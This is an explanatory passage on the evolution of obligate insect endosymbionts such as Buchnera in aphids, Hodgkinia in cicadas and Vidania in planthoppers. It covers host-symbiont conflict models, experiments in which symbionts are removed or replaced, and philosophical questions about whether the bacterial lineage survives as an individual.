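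*Buchnera* has done very well if success is measured by number of descendants. A field with ten million mature aphids would hold about 56 trillion *Buchnera* cells, all descended from a bacterium that entered an insect more than 160 million years ago. The aphid feeds and houses the bacteria and carries them to new plants. An evolutionary biologist who uses this measure has no obvious reason to discount the bacteria for being unable to live alone, and would count wheat and dogs as successful too.

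This reply has two problems. First, it considers only a survivor. Many other bacteria must have entered insects and died out, so the success of *Buchnera* does not show that entering an insect benefits bacteria on average. Second, it does not compare the number of descendants *Buchnera* has with the number it would have had outside insects, which might have been higher. The number of living cells is a fair measure of how *Buchnera* has done for most purposes, but it cannot show that *Buchnera* gained from living in insects.

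The bacteria can also be numerous and still be in conflict with their hosts. Richards and Moran (2024) write in *Symbiosis* that even in long-established endosymbioses, selection pushes each partner in directions that often harm the other, and that this can trap the symbiont.

### Two traits and two levels of selection

Lynch and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out which partner comes out ahead once neither can leave. They gave each partner a single trait that sums up the effects of many sites in its DNA. The symbiont's trait, *s*, is positive if the symbiont supplies the host and negative if it draws resources from the host. The host's trait, *h*, is positive if the host extracts resources from the symbiont and negative if it provides them. When both are zero, neither partner affects the other beyond the fact that they cannot separate. The fitness of the host, *W*ₕ, and of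 the symbiont, *W*ₛ, are

*W*ₕ = e^(α*s* + δ*h*)

*W*ₛ = e^(−(β*s* + ε*h*))

The four Greek letters are positive coefficients that set how strongly each trait affects each partner. A fitness of 1 is neutral. Because of the minus sign, anything that raises the host's fitness lowers the symbiont's, and vice versa. The table shows the result when all four coefficients are 0.01 and each trait is either 50 or −50, values chosen only for illustration.

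| Symbiont trait *s* | Host trait *h* | Host fitness | Symbiont fitness | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2.72 | 0.37 | The host exploits the symbiont |
| −50 | −50 | 0.37 | 2.72 | The symbiont exploits the host |
| −50 | 50 | 1 | 1 | Each takes from the other |
| 50 | −50 | 1 | 1 | Each gives to the other |

When the coefficients are equal, one partner gains only as much as the other loses. Both can gain if each takes something that matters more to itself than to its partner. Suppose α and ε, the effects on the partner, are 0.005, while β and δ, the effects on the owner of the trait, stay at 0.01. If each takes from the other, with *s* at −50 and *h* at 50, both have a fitness of about 1.28.

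Selection acts on the symbiont's trait at two levels. When a mutation makes one of a host's *K* symbionts slightly more selfish, that cell reproduces faster than its neighbours by a fraction of about β. The earlier formula for a mutation's chance of spreading implies that a selfish mutation is about e^(2β*K*) times as likely as a cooperative one to take over the host. The host's trait, *h*, does not affect this competition because it is the same for all symbionts in one host.

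Among hosts, selection runs the other way. A host with more cooperative symbionts has more offspring, by a fraction of about α per step. In a population of *N* hosts, this favours cooperative mutations by a factor of e^(2α*N*). If symbionts pass only from parent to offspring, the two effects combine into e^(2(α*N* − β*K*)). Cooperation wins when α*N* is larger than β*K*, so the critical number of hosts is

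*N* = β*K* / α

The symbiont evolves to exploit the host when there are fewer hosts than this critical number, and to serve the host when there are more. In the next table, α and β are both 0.0001, each host has 10,000 symbionts, and mutations are equally likely in either direction. With these values, the critical number is 10,000 hosts.

| Number of hosts | Share of the symbiont's sites in the cooperative state |
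|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 88% |
| 50,000 | 99.97% |

Strict inheritance from mother to offspring therefore aligns the partners' interests only if there are enough hosts for selection among hosts to outweigh selection within each host. The result has some independent support, since the geneticist Motoo Kimura derived the same tipping point in 1983 for altruism in groups within a single species.

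In this model, any movement of symbionts between hosts makes cooperation harder because it helps selfish genes to spread. Let *m* be the chance that a host receives one symbiont from elsewhere in each generation. The critical number of hosts becomes β*K* / (α − 2*m*β). With the values in the table, it rises from 10,000 to 12,500 if *m* is 0.1 and to 50,000 if *m* is 0.4. If *m* is 0.5 or more, no number of hosts is large enough. In O'Fallon's model, by contrast, some movement helped selection to clear damaged genes.

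When symbionts moved often between hosts, the simulations frequently ended in a stalemate. Host and symbiont each evolved to take more from the other, and the host finished no fitter than it started. Lynch and colleagues conclude that many apparent mutualisms may be stalemates, or even cases in which the symbiont exploits the host. Garcia and Gerardo suspect the reverse, that the host exploits the symbiont. The model also produces this outcome when symbionts are strictly inherited and there are many hosts, and Lynch and colleagues call it the "evolutionary enslavement" of the symbiont.

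Whether the bacteria benefit depends on the measure of success. In the model, a cooperative symbiont has a fitness below 1 because *W*ₛ measures how it would fare in competition with other symbionts inside a host. Yet above the critical number, the cooperative type fills the host population because hosts that carry it leave more offspring. That is a gain for the bacteria if success means leaving descendants.

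### What the model leaves out

For simplicity, the model treats hosts and symbionts as asexual, with one copy of each gene, and assumes that the effects of different sites add up. Every host carries the same number of symbionts, all of one type except while a new mutation is spreading or disappearing. The formulas assume that mutations arise rarely enough to spread one at a time. The environment is stable, the partners already depend on each other completely, and the rate at which symbionts move between hosts cannot evolve. In the model, one partner's gain rises steadily with the other's loss, whereas a real aphid can use only a limited amount of an amino acid.

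Lynch and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions. Letting symbionts divide more often than their hosts did not change the outcome, provided their mutation and movement rates per division fell in proportion. When several mutations spread at once, they interfered with one another, and cooperation required more hosts. Symbionts that could increase their own numbers inside a host evolved to be more selfish, because drift among them became weaker.

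In the model, the host's trait cannot change which symbiont wins inside a host, so symbionts cannot select for hosts that provide for them. The model can show selection among hosts forcing symbionts to cooperate, but its hosts never evolve to provide for their symbionts. Real aphids do provide for *Buchnera*, with duplicated transporter genes and specialised cells. They may do so only because a well-fed symbiont makes more amino acids, but the bacteria still get the food.

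The threshold for *Buchnera* depends on the value used for *K*. In the model, *K* determines how strongly chance acts within a host, so the effective population size of 10 to 20 is a better figure than the 5.6 million cells in a mature aphid. If α and β are equal, a few dozen aphids would then be enough for cooperation, whereas using the cell count would require more than 5.6 million. The bottleneck that lets harmful mutations build up in *Buchnera* also leaves little opportunity for selection to spread selfish mutations.

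Some mutations that help the bacteria but harm the aphid could still spread. If *K* is 20, a mutation that speeds up reproduction inside the aphid by 5% while lowering the aphid's fitness by only 0.01% per generation would raise the critical number to 10,000 aphids. Aphid numbers crash every winter, and whole colonies are clones of one female through spring and summer, so the effective number of hosts may be far smaller than the number of insects. The *Buchnera* mutation that lowers heat tolerance in pea aphids may have spread this way. Overall, though, the model predicts that *Buchnera* will serve its host, because it is strictly inherited and its effective numbers are small.

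Lynch and colleagues also allow that an obligate partnership can begin by making possible a way of life that neither partner could manage alone, and they cite sap-feeding insects as an example. Aphids could not live on sap without *Buchnera*, so the bacterium's habitat exists partly because of it. Any comparison of *Buchnera*'s growth inside an aphid with a baseline outside takes the supply of aphids as given, so it leaves out what may be the largest part of the bacterium's gain.

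## Mutual dependence, replacement and extinction

*Buchnera* and the pea aphid both die out if separated, but they depend on each other in different ways. *Buchnera* can live only in aphids, while the aphid needs *Buchnera* chiefly to make essential amino acids. Another microbe might be able to do the same for the aphid, in which case a line of aphids could survive the loss of *Buchnera*. Researchers have tested this by removing insects' bacteria and, in some experiments, giving the insects different ones.

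### Aphids without *Buchnera*

Antibiotics can remove *Buchnera* from a living aphid. In *Effects of Endosymbiont Disruption on the Nutritional Dynamics of the Pea Aphid*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2018) stood bean plants in solutions of six antibiotics, let newborn pea aphids feed on the plants for two days, and then moved the aphids to untreated plants. On day 6, a DNA test still detected *Buchnera* in aphids from all six treatments. By day 11, it detected none in aphids given rifampicin or oxytetracycline. The team used rifampicin for its main comparison.

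At 11 days old, healthy aphids were 3.3 mm long on average and weighed 3.53 mg. The treated aphids were 1.8 mm long and weighed 1.24 mg, about 65% less. They also contained much less protein and more fat, perhaps because they turned sugar they could not use for growth into fat. None reproduced. The antibiotic itself may have stunted the aphids somewhat, so the loss of *Buchnera* may not account for the whole difference in size.

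Aphids that lose *Buchnera* can stop reproducing without dying sooner. *Host plants and obligate endosymbionts are not the sources for biosynthesis* reports that antibiotics ended reproduction in two aphid species, *Myzus persicae* and *Aphis gossypii*, but had no significant effect on how long *Myzus persicae* lived.

Bennett and Moran (2015) report in *Heritable symbiosis* that female aphids that lose *Buchnera* to antibiotics, heat or old age have few or no young, even when their diet contains enough nutrients. They describe this as a kind of addiction. For about 150 million years, every aphid embryo in these lineages developed with *Buchnera* present, so mutations that were harmful only without the bacteria could spread. Aphid development now goes wrong when *Buchnera* is missing, whether or not the aphid is short of amino acids.

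However, Koga, Tsuchida and Fukatsu (2003), in *Changing partners in an obligate symbiosis*, found that another bacterium can replace *Buchnera* in pea aphids. Aphids with no *Buchnera* could survive and reproduce if they carried a bacterium now called *Serratia symbiotica*, which pea aphids can normally do without. It moved into the bacteriocytes that *Buchnera* usually occupies and provided what the aphids had lost, including whatever the embryo needs besides food.

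*Serratia* can keep aphids without *Buchnera* fertile. In aphids that still had *Buchnera*, however, it suppressed *Buchnera*, and the aphids grew and reproduced less well.

### *E. coli* in place of a native symbiont

Koga's team used a bacterium that already lived in aphids, but experiments with the stinkbug *Plautia stali* show that a bacterium with no history in an insect can also take over some of a symbiont's functions. This stinkbug depends on *Pantoea* bacteria, which live in small sacs along its gut rather than inside its cells. The mother smears them on her eggs, and the newborn nymphs (young insects) lick them up. Researchers can therefore sterilise the surface of the eggs and feed the nymphs a different bacterium. In earlier work, they used a fast-mutating strain of *E. coli*. Within several months to a year, some of the evolving strains had become much better at keeping the insects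 alive.

Cai, Moriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs*, compared one of these evolved strains with five natural symbionts in stinkbugs from mainland Japan. The native symbiont of these stinkbugs, *Pantoea* A, does not grow in culture. The other four, *Pantoea* C to F, do, and came from stinkbugs on Japan's southwestern islands. They also tested ordinary *E. coli* and a strain with a single disabled gene, *cyaA*.

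| Bacterium given to the nymphs | Share that became adults | Eggs in first 30 days of adult life | Days from adulthood to first eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pantoea* A (native) | 71.7% | about 300 | 5–6 |
| *Pantoea* D, E and F | 46.1–56.1% | about 200 | 8–10 |
| *Pantoea* C | 19.5% | about 200 | 8–10 |
| Evolved *E. coli* | 56.5% | under 100 | over 10 |
| *E. coli* without *cyaA* | 56.0% | under 100 | over 10 |
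| Ordinary *E. coli* | 3.9% | under 100 | longest delay |

The evolved *E. coli* kept nymphs alive about as well as most of the island symbionts did, but its adult hosts laid far fewer eggs. Survival multiplied by the number of eggs, a rough measure of the overall effect, was about 215 eggs per female nymph with *Pantoea* A in the period and fewer than 57 with the evolved *E. coli*. The earlier experiment had selected insects for survival to adulthood and for body colour, so it had not favoured bacteria that increased egg production.

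Cai and colleagues then fed nymphs equal mixtures of *E. coli* and a natural symbiont. The evolved *E. coli* displaced all four island symbionts and, in most insects, *Pantoea* A. The strain without *cyaA* outnumbered *Pantoea* A in young nymphs but lost to it by adulthood. The evolved strain had picked up 37 substitutions and three deletions, so some of its other mutations probably helped it compete.

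The native symbiont lost even though it was much better for the insect. A mother smears almost pure *Pantoea* on her eggs, so the bacteria seldom face rivals. Cai and colleagues suggest that selection may therefore have improved what the bacteria do for the insect while weakening their ability to compete. The experiment also removed the native symbiont's usual head start by mixing the two bacteria in equal amounts in the insects' drinking water.

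Even if *E. coli* took over in some wild stinkbugs, it might not spread. Families that kept *Pantoea* A would lay about four times as many eggs, so if mothers passed *E. coli* only to their own young, it would soon become rare. To persist, it would have to move between families often enough to make up for the lost eggs. *Buchnera* is probably safer from such a takeover than *Pantoea*, because it lives inside cells and enters the embryo before birth.

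### How one bacterial mutation limits the aphid

One strain of *Buchnera* can also replace another. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Always and Forever*, some of a mother's *Buchnera* briefly float outside her cells before infecting the developing embryo. Nancy Moran and Yueli Yun used this stage to exchange strains between pea aphids. They kept the recipients at 35 °C for four hours, which greatly reduced their own *Buchnera*, and then injected a genetically different strain from other pea aphids. The recipients became more tolerant of heat, and *Bacterial symbionts, Buchnera, and starvation on wing dimorphism in English grain aphid* describes the increase as dramatic.

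The experiment shows that a *Buchnera* lineage can live in aphids from a different family line, at least within the same species. It also shows that an aphid's heat tolerance depends partly on its bacteria.

Dunbar, Wilson and colleagues (2007), in *Aphid Thermal Tolerance Is Governed by a Point Mutation in Bacterial Symbionts*, measured the effects of the single-base deletion in *Buchnera* that makes pea aphids less tolerant of heat. The deletion shortens a run of eleven adenines to ten in the start signal for *ibpA*, a gene whose protein helps protect other proteins from heat damage. After four hours at 35 °C, *ibpA* activity rose 25- to 42-fold in two lines with the normal start signal but did not rise significantly in a line with the mutation.

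To measure the effect on the insects, the team compared aphids descended from a single female, some with the normal *Buchnera* and some with the mutant. They heated the aphids to about 35 °C for four hours on the second day after birth. This resembles the heat a young aphid meets when it falls from its plant onto hot ground, where the air can be 5 to 25 °C warmer than among the leaves.

By adulthood, the heated aphids with normal *Buchnera* had about 30% as many of the bacteria as unheated aphids, while the heated aphids with the mutant had less than 0.1% as many. The heated aphids with the mutant weighed 1.05 mg on average, compared with 2.38 mg for those with normal *Buchnera*, and most of them never reproduced.

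The mutation helped aphids in cool conditions. At a constant 15 °C, most aphids carrying the mutant bacteria began to reproduce within 48 hours of becoming adults, while most aphids without them took longer. Those with the mutant bacteria also produced young faster at both 15 °C and 20 °C. Because the mutation helped both partners in cool laboratory cultures, its spread there does not necessarily mean that the bacteria gained at the aphids' expense.

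Dunbar and colleagues found the mutation in 13% of the wild pea aphids they sampled. It was present in samples from Wisconsin and New York but absent from those from Arizona and Utah. This pattern would be expected if hot weather eliminates the mutation, but four states are too few to establish a link with climate.

An aphid with the mutant *Buchnera* may be unable to breed after one hot afternoon, even if its own heat-protection genes work. Other insects face similar limits. Bennett and Moran cite carpenter ants, whose endosymbiont *Blochmannia* is also sensitive to heat.

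### The evolutionary rabbit hole

Bennett and Moran compare obligate symbiosis to falling down a rabbit hole. The host gains a way of life it could not have alone, but it can rarely give up the partnership, and the bacterium keeps deteriorating. Drift and selfish mutations make the bacterium less useful to its host, and selection among insects then favours compensating changes, such as host genes that replace the functions of lost bacterial genes.

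Compensating for lost genes helps the insect in the short term but allows the bacterium to lose more, which the insect must then keep compensating for. In Bennett and Moran's view, this is why obligate endosymbionts have smaller genomes than pathogens that also live only in hosts. Hosts do not evolve to support a pathogen, so it has to keep the genes it needs to maintain itself.

Gene loss can also restrict where the insect can live. Some aphids cause plants to form galls, swellings in which the sap is probably richer in nutrients. In several of these aphids, *Buchnera* has lost the pathways for making some nutrients, so the aphids must get them from their food. Their descendants may be unable to return to ordinary sap, which would leave them without suitable food if the plants that provide the richer sap became scarce.

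A smaller range usually means fewer insects, and therefore fewer bacteria and stronger genetic drift. Speciation has a similar effect because it divides one population into two smaller ones.

Living with symbionts may also have weakened aphids' defences. Aphids lack many of the genes that other insects use to detect and kill certain bacteria, and bacterial pathogens can infect them while they feed. Losing these genes may have helped aphids house *Buchnera*, but biologists do not know whether the loss came before or after *Buchnera* arrived.

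The evidence for the individual steps is good. *Buchnera* strains have continued to lose genes, and the heat experiments show how much harm one mutation can do. The evidence that the process drives insects to extinction is much weaker. Sap feeders have flourished despite their dependence on bacteria, with about 13,000 described species of planthoppers and more than 20,000 of leafhoppers. Moss bugs are about as old and also have an obligate endosymbiont, but there are only about 24 species. Bennett and Moran attribute this small number to the bugs' diet of certain mosses, not to their bacteria.

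Bennett and Moran acknowledge that most of these partnerships are millions of years old, so new species must often have formed faster than old ones died out. They even expect symbiosis to make new species form faster. As each population of insects adapts to its own changing bacteria, its genes may become incompatible with those of other populations. Testing this would require comparing groups with and without endosymbionts, but counts of insect species and their family trees are too incomplete for that.

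Mitochondria show that long dependence need not end in collapse. In animals, selection among the cells that produce eggs removes many mitochondria with harmful mutations before they reach the next generation. Mitochondria also have few genes for copying themselves, so selfish mutations have less opportunity to arise. It is unknown how far sap-feeding insects screen their bacteria in a similar way.

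### New partners in nature

A few insects have escaped dependence on their symbionts by changing their diet, but more often insects acquire another microbe. The new microbe may live alongside the old one without replacing it immediately. At first, the two can make many of the same nutrients, but if each loses different pathways for making them, the insect ends up needing both.

In the aphid *Cinara cedri*, *Buchnera* can no longer make several amino acids, but the bacterium *Serratia symbiotica* has kept the pathways that *Buchnera* lost. Similar arrangements have evolved at least six times among aphids, usually with bacteria that began as optional symbionts. In some other aphids, a yeast-like fungus or another bacterium has completely replaced *Buchnera*. *Buchnera* still lives in nearly all aphid species, so complete replacement seems rare in aphids.

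In one tribe of spittlebugs, a relative of *Sodalis* has replaced the older symbiont *Zinderia*. The newcomer lives in a different type of cell from the one that houses *Zinderia* in other spittlebugs. The replacement therefore probably began when the newcomer settled elsewhere in the body while *Zinderia* was still present.

Replacement has been more common among planthoppers. Michalik and colleagues found no *Vidania* in 62 of the 149 species they sampled. Wherever both *Vidania* and its usual partner *Sulcia* were missing, they found fungi of the order Hypocreales, many of which kill insects. Fungi from this order have also repeatedly replaced old bacterial symbionts in other sap feeders, including several Japanese cicadas that have lost *Hodgkinia* but kept *Sulcia*.

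Some planthoppers have lost only *Sulcia*, including the family Derbidae and particular species in at least four other families. In one of these species, *Issus coleoptratus*, a fungus seems to have replaced it. A partnership can therefore end even after more than 260 million years. The loss of one partner often coincides with drastic gene loss in the other, as in the planthoppers that carry the two smallest *Vidania* genomes.

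A new partner can allow an insect to use new food sources. In sharpshooters, a group of leafhoppers, *Baumannia* replaced *Nasuia*. *Baumannia* can make many more nutrients, which may have helped sharpshooters switch from phloem sap to the more dilute xylem sap. Replacement also occurs in insects that do not feed on sap. *Nardonella* entered an ancestor of weevils about 125 million years ago, but a relative of *Sodalis* has since replaced it in grain weevils.

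The new partner's genome then begins to decay as well. Michalik, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Nutrient supplementation by genome-eroded Burkholderia symbionts of scale insects*, describe two scale insects with *Burkholderia* bacteria in their fat tissue. Scale insects originally had other symbionts, so *Burkholderia* is a relative newcomer. Most of its closest relatives cause disease in plants or animals. It still makes most of the essential amino acids, so the insect has gained a more capable partner, though it still depends on one. The *Burkholderia* genome has already shrunk to about 870 kb, the smallest yet sequenced in its genus.

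For the old bacterium, replacement means extinction in that line of insects, though its relatives may survive in other species.

### How *Hodgkinia* split

In some cicadas, *Hodgkinia* has split into several types of cell, each with only some of the original genes.

Suppose every *Hodgkinia* cell in a cicada has two necessary genes, A and B. A mutation disables A in one cell and B in another. If the cells can share what the genes produce, descendants of both damaged cells can survive as long as they live in the same insect. Drift may then eliminate the cells that still have both working genes. The cicada then needs both damaged types, and because *Hodgkinia* does not exchange DNA, the two working genes cannot come together in one genome again. Each type can later split in the same way.

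Together, the types still carry the genes of the original *Hodgkinia*, so the cicada gets roughly the same benefit as before. But it has to maintain more bacteria and pass every type to each egg. If ten bacteria enter an egg at random from two equally common types, the chance that one type is missing is about 0.2%. With 20 equally common types, about 11% of eggs would lack at least one type even if each egg received 100 bacteria. Each egg would need about 200 to reduce that risk to 0.07%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the need to pass on every type may explain why cicadas with a split *Hodgkinia* pass more bacteria to each egg.

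*Hodgkinia* has split most severely in periodical cicadas (*Magicicada*), North American insects that spend 13 or 17 years underground before emerging as adults. Michalik's team notes that maintaining these bacteria appears to be a heavy burden on the cicada. If the splitting continues, the burden could eventually become more than the cicada can bear. Periodical cicadas are still numerous, though, and biologists have not observed the predicted decline.

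### Four possible outcomes

Michalik and colleagues list four ways a partnership with a degenerating bacterium can develop. The table adds what each would mean for the two partners.

| Outcome | Possible example | Insect lineage | Original bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new stable state | The smallest *Vidania* strains | Survives | Survives with fewer genes |
| Continued decline | *Hodgkinia* in periodical cicadas | May die out | Dies out if the insect does |
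| Redundancy | Some leafhoppers of the subfamily Typhlocybinae | Survives without needing it | Disappears |
| Replacement | Planthoppers with fungi | Survives with a new partner | Disappears |

In two of the four outcomes, the insect survives without the bacterium. In none does the bacterium survive without the insect.

The evidence for a new stable state is mixed. The similarity of the two smallest *Vidania* genomes suggests that genome reduction stops at a common point. But microscopy of *Malenia bosnica*, the host of one of these strains, showed signs of degeneration in the cells that house *Vidania* in some specimens. These cells also contained unusually many mitochondria. Michalik's team saw the same features in several related planthoppers that have a reduced *Vidania* and no *Sulcia*. The cells may be degenerating because the partnership is failing, or simply because they are ageing,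 since the specimens were adults and some insects break down these cells once they have finished growing. Comparing young and old insects of the same species would help to distinguish these explanations.

The leafhoppers in the third row have switched from sap to the contents of leaf cells, which contain more of the nutrients that symbionts usually supply. Some seem to have lost their old bacteria as a result. This is the closest known thing to an escape from mutual dependence, and only the insect can escape this way.

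One lineage can also have more than one outcome over time. A bacterium may live stably with its insect hosts for 100 million years and then be lost when the insects change their diet or acquire a fungus.

### Partnerships that left no trace

To find out how often each outcome occurs, biologists would need to know how many partnerships began and how each ended. But they can study the genomes only of bacteria that are still alive or died recently. Fossils can show that an insect once existed, but not whether its bacteria were failing when it died out. An insect that died because heat killed its symbiont would leave much the same fossil as one killed directly by a predator or a change of climate.

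The number of living species is a poor guide to how many died out. Suppose aphids began as one species 160 million years ago and now number 5,000. If no species ever died out, each would have needed about a 5.3% chance per million years of producing a new one. But a 14.6% chance of producing a new species and a 10% chance of extinction would also lead to about 5,000 species on average, counting only the groups that survived. At those rates, about two thirds of groups that began with a single species would have disappeared completely. Partnerships between insects and endosymbionts could therefore look safe to someone who saw only the surviving groups.

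Replacements are easier to detect than extinctions, but only if some related insects have kept the original bacterium. Biologists can tell that many planthoppers have lost *Vidania* because many others still have it. If all planthoppers had switched to fungi, biologists might never have guessed that *Vidania* existed. Counting species can also exaggerate the number of replacements. The 62 planthopper species without *Vidania* may represent fewer than 62 losses, since a single loss in an ancestor would affect all of its descendants.

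The oldest partnership in the Hemiptera may be missing from the record. Bennett and Moran propose that a symbiont allowed the first Hemiptera to diversify, before the ancestors of aphids and cicadas separated. Its identity is unknown. It may have been an ancestor of one of today's endosymbionts, or it may have disappeared from every insect that once carried it.

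## Persistence: in what sense the bacterial lineage survives

The simplest argument that *Buchnera* has survived is that a lineage persists as long as its line of descent is unbroken. Every *Buchnera* cell alive today descends by cell division from a bacterium that entered an ancestor of aphids more than 160 million years ago.

The reasoning is valid, and the match between the family trees of the bacteria and their insects supports the claim about descent. But unbroken descent is a weak test of survival. It distinguishes *Buchnera* from lineages that ended, such as the *Vidania* once carried by planthoppers that now live with fungi instead. Because every living thing has an unbroken line of ancestors going back to early cells, the test does not distinguish a lineage that has kept its abilities from one that has lost nearly all of them.

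Survival can mean only that the bacterium has not died out, or it can also mean that the bacterium still reproduces, evolves by natural selection, maintains itself and can adapt when conditions change. A lineage can do some of these things but not others.

### Its own reproduction

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith starts from an everyday idea of reproduction, in which one or more parents produce a new individual of broadly the same kind. Growth instead adds material to an existing individual. In organisms that reproduce asexually, the two can be hard to tell apart.

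In 1977 the American ecologist Daniel Janzen argued that a whole asexual clone is one individual. He described the dandelions that grow from unfertilised seeds as scattered parts of a single plant, like a large tree with no trunk, and treated aphids the same way. *Buchnera* is asexual, so by this reasoning most of its cell divisions would count as growth. Each strain would be one scattered individual, and its persistence would be the survival of an organism as well as a lineage.

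Godfrey-Smith rejects the view that bacteria dividing without mutating are only growing, because it cannot account for evolution in bacteria. Suppose two strains grow in a dish containing a toxin that only one can tolerate. That strain becomes more common by natural selection. If division without mutation were only growth, neither strain would be reproducing and there would be no selection. *Buchnera* cells therefore reproduce when they divide.

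Endosymbionts differ in how much of this reproduction they carry out themselves. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, distinguishes simple reproducers, such as cells, from scaffolded reproducers, such as viruses and genes. A simple reproducer needs suitable surroundings but has its own machinery for reproducing, while a scaffolded reproducer relies on outside machinery. *Buchnera* is close to a simple reproducer, since it still has the genes for making its own proteins. The smallest *Vidania* strains are closer to viruses, because the planthopper probably supplies enzymes they need to copy DNA and make proteins.

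Viruses reproduce and evolve using another cell's machinery, so relying on such machinery does not rule out reproduction. When a bacterium such as *Vidania* divides, each new cell inherits part of the old one. A retrovirus such as HIV passes on its genetic sequence, but the infected cell builds the new virus particles from other material. The philosopher James Griesemer counts something as reproduction only if offspring are made from parts of their parents. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is too strict because it excludes retroviruses, but *Vidania* would count as reproducing on either view.

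### Its own variation and selection

Godfrey-Smith uses the term "Darwinian individual" for any member of a population that can evolve by natural selection. The members must vary, pass on their differences and reproduce at different rates partly because of those differences. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, he places such populations on a spectrum from clear to marginal cases.

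A population can move towards the marginal end when it becomes part of something larger. Godfrey-Smith calls this de-Darwinization, and his example is the cells of an animal's body. These cells still divide, mutate and pass on their mutations, but they differ very little because they all descend from one fertilised egg. A cell that outgrows its neighbours also gains no lasting reproductive advantage unless its descendants become eggs or sperm.

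Few *Buchnera* cells reach each new aphid, most of them are close relatives, and those in a male are not passed on. These conditions limit natural selection among the bacteria, but strains that share an aphid still compete, so *Buchnera* remains a Darwinian individual, though a restricted one.

*Buchnera* has kept its remaining genes largely because of selection among aphids. *Natural selection drove metabolic specialization of the chromatophore in Paulinella chromatophora* attributes the survival of *Buchnera*'s pathways for essential amino acids to host-level selection. Sabater-Muñoz and colleagues found that some endosymbiont genes are under stronger selection than the same genes in free-living relatives, even though selection on inherited symbionts is generally much less efficient. Most of these genes help the cell withstand harmful mutations. Selection has therefore kept *Buchnera* useful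 to the aphid and able to function despite the mutations it has accumulated.

### Self-maintenance

Some philosophers define an organism by its metabolism instead of its reproduction. In the version Godfrey-Smith describes, an organism is a system of different parts that work together to maintain its structure, using energy and materials from its surroundings. It might last indefinitely without reproducing.

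Every organism needs outside supplies. Humans, for example, need oxygen from plants and, like aphids, cannot make all of their amino acids. Self-maintenance is therefore better judged by whether an organism does the work of maintenance once it has those supplies. *Buchnera* does part of this work, since it makes proteins and runs its own metabolism. The smallest *Vidania* strains cannot make any protein without enzymes from elsewhere, so they do not maintain themselves in this sense.

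The self-maintaining system that the metabolic definition requires may be *Buchnera* and the aphid together, rather than the bacterium alone, because each keeps the other alive. Godfrey-Smith notes that this argument is hard to limit. If metabolic dependence makes two partners one organism, it is unclear why humans and the plants that supply their oxygen are not one organism too. He suggests that the influence of distant partners fades by degrees, so there may be no exact boundary. The case for a single organism is much stronger for *Buchnera* and the aphid than for humans and plants, because *Buchnera* lives inside the aphid's cells.

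### The capacity to adapt to change

A bacterium can respond to change by switching genes on and off during its life, and by evolving over generations. *Buchnera* has little ability to switch genes on and off, but it can still evolve. For example, aphids whose *Buchnera* carry the mutation that weakens the response to heat reproduce faster in cool conditions. But *Buchnera* rarely if ever acquires new genes, so evolution can only modify, rearrange or remove what it already has. It also cannot move to another kind of host when its own declines.

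The bacterial lineage's long survival is weak evidence that it can adapt. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* notes that biologists regard obligate partnerships as less stable than others, because either side may lose its partner, yet some have lasted for millions of years. The bacteria may have survived partly because conditions inside an insect cell have changed little. When conditions do change, often the insect adapts rather than the bacterium, sometimes by taking on a new microbe.

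This is the most demanding of the conditions, and many free-living species would also do badly on it. Koalas could not survive the loss of eucalyptus trees, but they still persist today. A poor capacity to adapt makes a lineage more likely to go extinct in the future, but does not mean that it has already been lost.

The table applies the conditions to *Buchnera*, *Vidania* and the mitochondria of mammals. According to *Mitonuclear Interactions in the Maintenance of Mitochondrial Integrity*, mammalian mitochondria have genes for 13 proteins and for the RNAs needed to make those proteins.

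| Condition | *Buchnera* of the pea aphid | Smallest *Vidania* strains | Mitochondria of mammals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken descent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its own reproduction | Yes, inside the aphid | Yes, but probably with host machinery | Yes, but with host machinery |
| Its own heritable variation, open to selection | Yes, though restricted | Probably; not measured within an insect | Yes, in a few genes |
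| Self-maintenance | In part | No | No |
| Capacity to adapt to change | Low | Very low | Very low without changes in host genes |

As Godfrey-Smith points out, mitochondria reproduce on a partly independent schedule, which supports the seemingly generous entry for their reproduction. Even after more than 1.5 billion years, they have not become completely passive parts of the cell. A cell normally copies its nuclear DNA once before it divides, while its mitochondria multiply and die all the time and end up in the two daughter cells more or less at random.

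### One individual or two

The table treats each bacterium as separate from its host. Alternatively, the aphid and *Buchnera* may have become one evolutionary individual, a unit that reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole. Biologists call this a transition in individuality. It is fraternal when the parts are relatives, like the cells of a body, and egalitarian when they are unrelated, like the partners that formed the first cell with mitochondria. The partners in an egalitarian transition need not have joined on equal terms.

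Godfrey-Smith gives three signs that a collection of living things reproduces as a unit: its life cycle passes through a narrow bottleneck, only some of its parts can give rise to the next generation, and its parts are closely integrated. All three are matters of degree, and an aphid with its *Buchnera* ranks high on each. The insect starts from a single egg cell, although about 1,800 bacteria join it. Only the bacteria that enter eggs or embryos have descendants in the next generation, and neither partner can reproduce without the other. An animal that picks up its gut bacteria from its surroundings does not reproduce as a unit with them, even if it cannot digest food without them.

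In 2009, the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed a different test, under which something is an organism if its parts cooperate almost completely and have very little conflict. Reproduction as a unit matters mainly because it helps bring this about. The pea aphid and *Buchnera* clearly cooperate, so the result depends on how much conflict remains. Strict inheritance from the mother keeps conflict low, but mutations can still spread because they help the bacteria that carry them. So few of these mutations have been measured that we can reasonably call the pair close to a single organism, but not certainly one.

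The philosopher of biology Adrian Stencel (2016), in *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis*, goes further and treats the aphid and *Buchnera* as one reproducing unit. He argues that a free-living bacterium competes with other bacteria for food, but once it lives inside an insect and passes to the insect's young, its success depends on how that insect fares against other insects. Stencel concludes that comparing an endosymbiont's fitness with that of a free-living relative makes no sense, because what counts as success in one competition may be irrelevant or harmful in the other. Rapid division, for example, helps a free-living bacterium but can damage an endosymbiont's host.

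This is a good reason to distrust comparisons of growth rates, but it does not show that the bacteria don't compete with each other. Two strains of *Buchnera* in one aphid compete under the same conditions, so their fitness can be compared directly. The bacteria compete among themselves and also, together with their host, against other aphids. Their merger with the host is complete only to the extent that competition among the bacteria no longer matters.

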